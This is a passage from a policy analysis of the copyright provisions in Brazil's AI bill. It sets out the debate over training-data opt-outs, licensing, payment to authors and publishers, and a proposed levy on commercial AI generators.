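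Whether the proposal conflicts with the Berne Convention probably depends on how Congress words it. A law that declared copying in California an infringement of Brazilian copyright would conflict with article 5(2), whereas a charge on offering a system in Brazil would apply to an activity that takes place there. The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent. Under its preamble, suppliers of general-purpose models should respect European reservations of rights wherever they trained the models. But the act requires a compliance policy, not a payment, so the Brazilian proposal would go further.

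The convention may cause more trouble over who gets paid. It generally requires a country to treat foreign authors like its own, but article 65 makes payment to foreigners depend on reciprocity. If the payment counts as copyright, that condition could be challenged under the convention.

Charging for some models would also be hard. Schirru told the council that developers can train a system on the output of another model, a method called distillation, which weakens the link between the system and any human work. He suggests a separate levy on large commercial generators that could replace human creators. The levy would apply when a company puts a system on the market, so nobody would have to prove which works the company had used or where.

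### One novel, two developers

Suppose a novelist in Recife owns all the rights in her book and posts the full text on her website, with no paywall and no opt-out. A company in São Paulo and a company in California each copy it to train a commercial chatbot.

| Developer | Senate text | Government's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | Owes payment | Owes payment |
| California, sells in Brazil | Probably owes nothing | Owes payment |
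| California, does not sell in Brazil | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

Under the Senate text, the São Paulo company has to pay the novelist because its commercial purpose rules out the free exception in article 63. Article 65 does not specify whether it covers training abroad. On the usual territorial reading it does not, and American law governs the copying in California. The Californian company would plead fair use, with a good chance of success if *Bartz* is a guide. The two chatbots could then compete for the same Brazilian customers although only the local developer had paid for the book, which is the result Branco fears.

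The government's proposal would remove that advantage inside Brazil, because both companies would owe the novelist money and the São Paulo company would gain nothing by moving its training to California. The advantage would remain in other countries. If both companies sold only in Mexico, the São Paulo company would still owe payment for training in Brazil, while its rival would owe nothing under Brazilian law.

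If the novelist opted out of training, the São Paulo company would have to exclude her book or negotiate a licence. The Californian company might still rely on fair use, which does not depend on her consent.

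## What does Branco want the law to say about mining, opt-out, licensing and payment?

Branco wants developers to be free to mine any work they can lawfully access, without asking or paying, unless its owner has opted out. They would need a licence for opted-out works, anything behind a paywall and structured databases. If a model's output substantially reproduces a protected work, the output would infringe copyright even if the training was lawful. Branco presented this proposal to deputies in September 2025 with one slide of amendments, and repeated its main points to the Social Communication Council in August 2026. Neither version is draft legislation, and both leave some difficult choices unresolved.

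Under these rules a developer could copy a cooking blog for free but would need a licence for a newspaper's subscriber-only archive. The rules are less clear about a developer who buys an ordinary subscription to the newspaper, or who finds one of its articles that a reader has pasted on an open forum. In 2026 Branco asked Congress to define lawful access objectively, but he did not say how he would decide such cases.

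Branco also leaves unclear whether an opt-out would let the copyright owner refuse altogether or only require the developer to pay. He probably means that the owner may refuse or name a price, because he lists opt-out beside licensing, and a licence needs consent.

Branco's rule on outputs would cover a chatbot that recites a songwriter's lyrics, but not a new picture in an illustrator's style, because copyright does not protect style.

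### Amendments to articles 62, 63 and 65

Branco first asks whether article 62, which sets out the disclosure duty, should cover all AI or only generative AI. He told deputies that a database of medical or climate records may be protected by copyright, but that a system using it will rarely produce anything that replaces the original data. He would therefore distinguish technical uses from expressive ones.

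He also wants the published summaries to meet a minimum technical standard, with machine-readable metadata in a format that different programs can process. In 2026 he added that they should give aggregated information about sources. He thinks a list of every work is not feasible because many works have no title and others share one. A photographer could learn from such a summary that a company had copied a certain photo-sharing site, but not whether the copies included her own pictures. That may be enough for public scrutiny, but it is less helpful to an owner who has opted out and suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out.

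At the 2025 hearing, the AI researcher Cortiz said a developer can record what goes into a training dataset, but he considered it technically unworkable to summarize what a chatbot fetches from the web, because that depends on each user's question.

Branco would amend article 63, the exception for research bodies, by replacing the ban on commercial purposes with a condition that the use must not compete with the normal exploitation of the work. The article already contains such a condition, so the amendment would mostly remove that ban. A university could then mine medical articles for drug interactions with funding from a drug company, because a list of interactions would not replace the articles. A start-up would still fall outside the exception because it is not a research or cultural institution.

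The amendment to article 65 would cover the start-up. Branco wants to replace the general duty to pay with free mining, plus guaranteed payment to authors where there is an opt-out or a need for a licence. This is hard to reconcile with the competition test. A commercial image generator may well compete with the drawings used to train it, yet under his article 65 it could use any openly available drawing whose owner had not opted out. Perhaps he means article 63 to protect research even against an opt-out, as the Senate text does, and article 65 to govern everyone else, though he has not said so.

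On his slide, he also calls for revising article 65's fourth paragraph. According to the Chamber's transcript, he told deputies that he had no time to discuss it and would send the committee his comments. He did not give his reasons at either hearing.

Allan Rocha de Souza (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Direitos Autorais*, took a similar position before the same committee a day earlier. He would go further on research, adding an explicit right to research and allowing partnerships between public bodies and companies.

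### Does opting out work?

Opting out matters more in Branco's scheme than in the Senate text, because under his scheme an owner who does nothing gets no payment. A songwriter who has never heard of opt-outs would in effect license her songs for free.

Website owners can opt out by using a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages. Cortiz told deputies that the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, was working on finer controls. A robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it, so the songwriter's file has no effect on other sites where fans post her lyrics.

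Government officials doubt that publishers can use the opt-out in practice. Marcos de Souza told the council that in Europe, companies also remove publishers from their search rankings if they opt out, so publishers think hard before doing so. He said there were several documented cases but named none. In Brazil, the competition authority, Cade, is investigating how Google's AI tools affect the news business. *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* reports that every outlet Cade heard from said its traffic was falling and that opting out was impossible. Those outlets have an interest in the investigation's result, and Cade is keeping its Brazilian data confidential.

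According to the same slides, the share of news searches that ended without a click rose from 56 to almost 69 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while visits from search engines to news sites fell from more than 2.3 billion to less than 1.7 billion. These figures show how much publishers have to lose, but they are not evidence that Google demotes sites that opt out. The threat of demotion is most credible where one company runs both the search engine and the AI system, since a newspaper does not risk its place in Google's search results by blocking OpenAI's crawler.

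The government has proposed two remedies to Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur: requiring companies to give owners the technical means to opt out, and forbidding companies to retaliate against owners who do. Branco could adopt both without changing his scheme. In 2026 he asked for clear rules on the opt-out's role but did not mention retaliation.

Marina Pita, deputy secretary for digital policies in the presidency, would prefer to reverse the default. In her model, every work is available for training, developers pay for it, and an owner who wants a separate deal notifies the collecting association. A songwriter who says nothing would then receive some payment. But developers would again owe money on nearly every work, which Branco thinks will drive them abroad.

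### Who can afford a licence?

Branco's objection to compulsory licensing would hold even if no developer could escape Brazilian law. He told the council that the law can adjust some burdens, such as transparency duties, to a company's size. But he said compulsory licences are expensive and are a barrier to entry, so start-ups might have to leave the market to the large technology companies.

The Senate text partly addresses his concern by requiring the price to take the developer's size into account. But a small developer would have as much work as a large one in finding and negotiating with thousands of owners. A collecting association, which Pita described as a single point of entry for AI companies, could reduce that work. The outcome would then depend on the tariff. Pita would leave the price to the market, supervised by the competition authority, so a start-up would have little idea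 of what it would owe.

Carla Egydio, of the digital news association, disputed the premise in 2025. She said the companies using Brazilian content are mainly large international ones that can pay, not thousands of small Brazilian firms. To help small firms, she suggested a public licensing policy that would give them a diverse library of Brazilian material. She and Branco may both be right, because she is describing today's market and he is worried about firms that do not exist yet.

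In 2026, Branco asked for duties that are gradual or differentiated according to company size, but he proposed no threshold. Such duties would spare small firms without excusing the large ones Egydio has in mind. Rocha de Souza suggests a floor based on revenue or number of users, and would charge only generative systems whose output can replace human work. A floor would need a rule for start-ups that train models for free and then sell themselves to a large company.

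Licensing also has problems for copyright owners. Schirru told the council that most existing deals cover written media and are between large AI companies and large media groups. Marcos de Souza added that the terms are generally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether journalists get a fair share. If Branco's scheme relies on deals of this kind, a small publisher may have the right to charge for its work but find no one willing to pay.

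### The illustrator and her publisher

Branco says that paying rights holders is correct as copyright law but does not solve the authors' problem, because an author may no longer hold the rights. Suppose an illustrator assigned the rights in her drawings to a publisher, and a developer now trains an image generator on them. Article 65 of the Senate text pays rights holders, so the publisher collects the payment and does not have to share it with her.

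Branco argues that a new right over training belongs to the author, and article 49 of Law 9.610 supports this. His argument may help her, since hardly anyone was training image generators in 2012. The publisher would reply that training is a form of reproduction, and that she assigned the right to reproduce her work. The argument would not help her if she had signed in 2025 and the contract had mentioned AI training.

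The government's proposal would protect her under either contract. Individuals would have a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer, and an association would have to collect the money for them and for very small companies. Branco thought this would help, but only with existing works. Caio Loures had asked whether the new right could coexist with the film industry's practice of assigning rights to the producer, but Branco did not address that practice.

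Much would depend on who runs the association. EGEDA Brasil, an audiovisual society, describes itself in its *Submissão à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial* as formed by and for rights holders, a term that includes companies. Rocha de Souza would have associations collect only for authors and performers, leaving companies to negotiate for themselves. Schirru warns that such associations do not represent every author. Marcos de Souza expects new ones to form and notes that Brazil has had collecting societies since 1917, when Chiquinha Gonzaga founded one for playwrights.

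Branco's scheme could leave the illustrator worse off than the Senate text would. If her publisher shows the drawings on an open website and does not opt out, the developer owes nothing to anyone. She cannot opt out herself, because article 64 gives that power to the rights holder. Branco wants the law to guarantee payment to authors, but allowing free mining leaves fewer cases in which any payment is due. To protect her, his scheme would at least have to let authors opt out themselves.

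The illustrator's loss of future commissions is a separate problem, which Branco in 2026 called the harder one to regulate. He told the council that if he tried to paint like an artist he admired, his own talent would limit him, however many lessons he took. With AI, a person without talent can produce a picture good enough for a book. The publisher may then stop hiring the illustrator, partly because developers trained the generator on drawings like hers, and no licence would cover the drawings she is no longer hired to make.

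Branco calls this substitutive use and wants the law to discourage it. He said so at both hearings but did not name a tax, a labelling rule or any other instrument for doing it.

### Would compensation help?

Drummond, of the actors' association Interartis, told Branco in 2025 that payment does solve part of the social problem. He described it as compensation for lost work, not a price for each use. During the pandemic, he said, 1,200 of the association's 3,000 artists asked it for help, some for R$600 to buy food, and it had enough money to help little more than a hundred. Branco answered that they did not disagree, and that he too wanted actors and authors at the centre of the payment system, not publishers, record labels and producers.

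Drummond's figures show that even a small payment could matter to many performers, but not how much AI companies would pay in or how much each of those 3,000 people would receive.

Marcos de Souza made a similar reply in 2026. He regards lost commissions as a side effect of AI that payment for mining and training would resolve, at least for creative professionals, because they would earn something from their past creations. This works for an illustrator whose drawings are already in a dataset, but not for one who leaves art school next year, because she faces the same loss of commissions and has no past creations to be paid for.

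Pita doubted that the interests of companies and artists diverge so much. She argued that the two earn money from each other, so a healthy publisher will value its raw material more. But this assumes that publishers will keep buying that material from people, which Branco doubts.

### News and unprotected facts

Suppose a reporter spends three weeks finding out that a mayor's brother owns the company that won a city contract. Copyright protects her article but not that fact, so a chatbot can restate it in different words without infringing her copyright. Branco told the council that finding such facts is journalism's largest cost.

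Pita replied that journalism is more than facts, since reporters also record them, put them in context and add opinion. This is true, and copyright protects much of that work, but a reader who only wants to know who owns the company doesn't need it.

Egydio told deputies that, according to international research, about 40 per cent of people who see an AI summary in their search results don't click on any of the links. Marcos de Souza gave the example of Business Insider, which cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. He blamed Google's AI. But Google didn't introduce its AI summaries to the general public in the United States until May 2024, so they cannot explain the whole decline in traffic.

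Free mining would suit newspapers with a paywall better than the open regional sites that Egydio represents. A paywalled newspaper could sell access to its archive, while an open site would have to opt out and find someone who wanted a licence. Neither could charge for facts alone. In 2026 Branco asked for a specific discussion of journalism's economic model. Egydio has suggested starting with separate funding mechanisms for training and for answers in search results.

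### Schirru's levy

Schirru's levy on large commercial generators comes closest to addressing the loss of future commissions. It could be a Cide, a federal contribution that Brazil already charges particular economic sectors. It would have a progressive rate, perhaps applied to subscriptions or gross revenue. The money would fund public AI research, cultural programmes and a basic income for creative workers, so the young illustrator with no past drawings could benefit.

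The idea has support among journalists. In 2025, the National Federation of Journalists proposed a Cide on large technology companies. Egydio also favours one for journalism, but insists that it should be based on the companies' economic impact, not their use of protected works.

Pita objects that copyright is a private right, so owners could still sue AI companies that had paid the levy. Marcos de Souza is more worried about the politics. He predicts that AI companies would complain of paying twice for the same thing, and that Congress would keep the levy, which would probably be low and predictable, and drop the payment for copyright. He believes such a law would be unconstitutional because the constitution lists authors' rights as fundamental rights.

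The constitutional objection has force against a levy that abolishes copyright payments, but much less against one that exists alongside them, as Schirru proposes. He told the council that an artist could receive both the basic income and a share of licence fees. The political objection is harder to answer, because no levy design can prevent Congress from choosing the cheaper of two payments. Marcos de Souza would therefore discuss a Cide only once Congress has secured the bill's copyright chapter.

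Branco spoke again after Schirru's presentation but did not comment on the levy. Schirru accepts that the levy would need a separate bill. He describes it as research in progress and has not yet proposed a rate.
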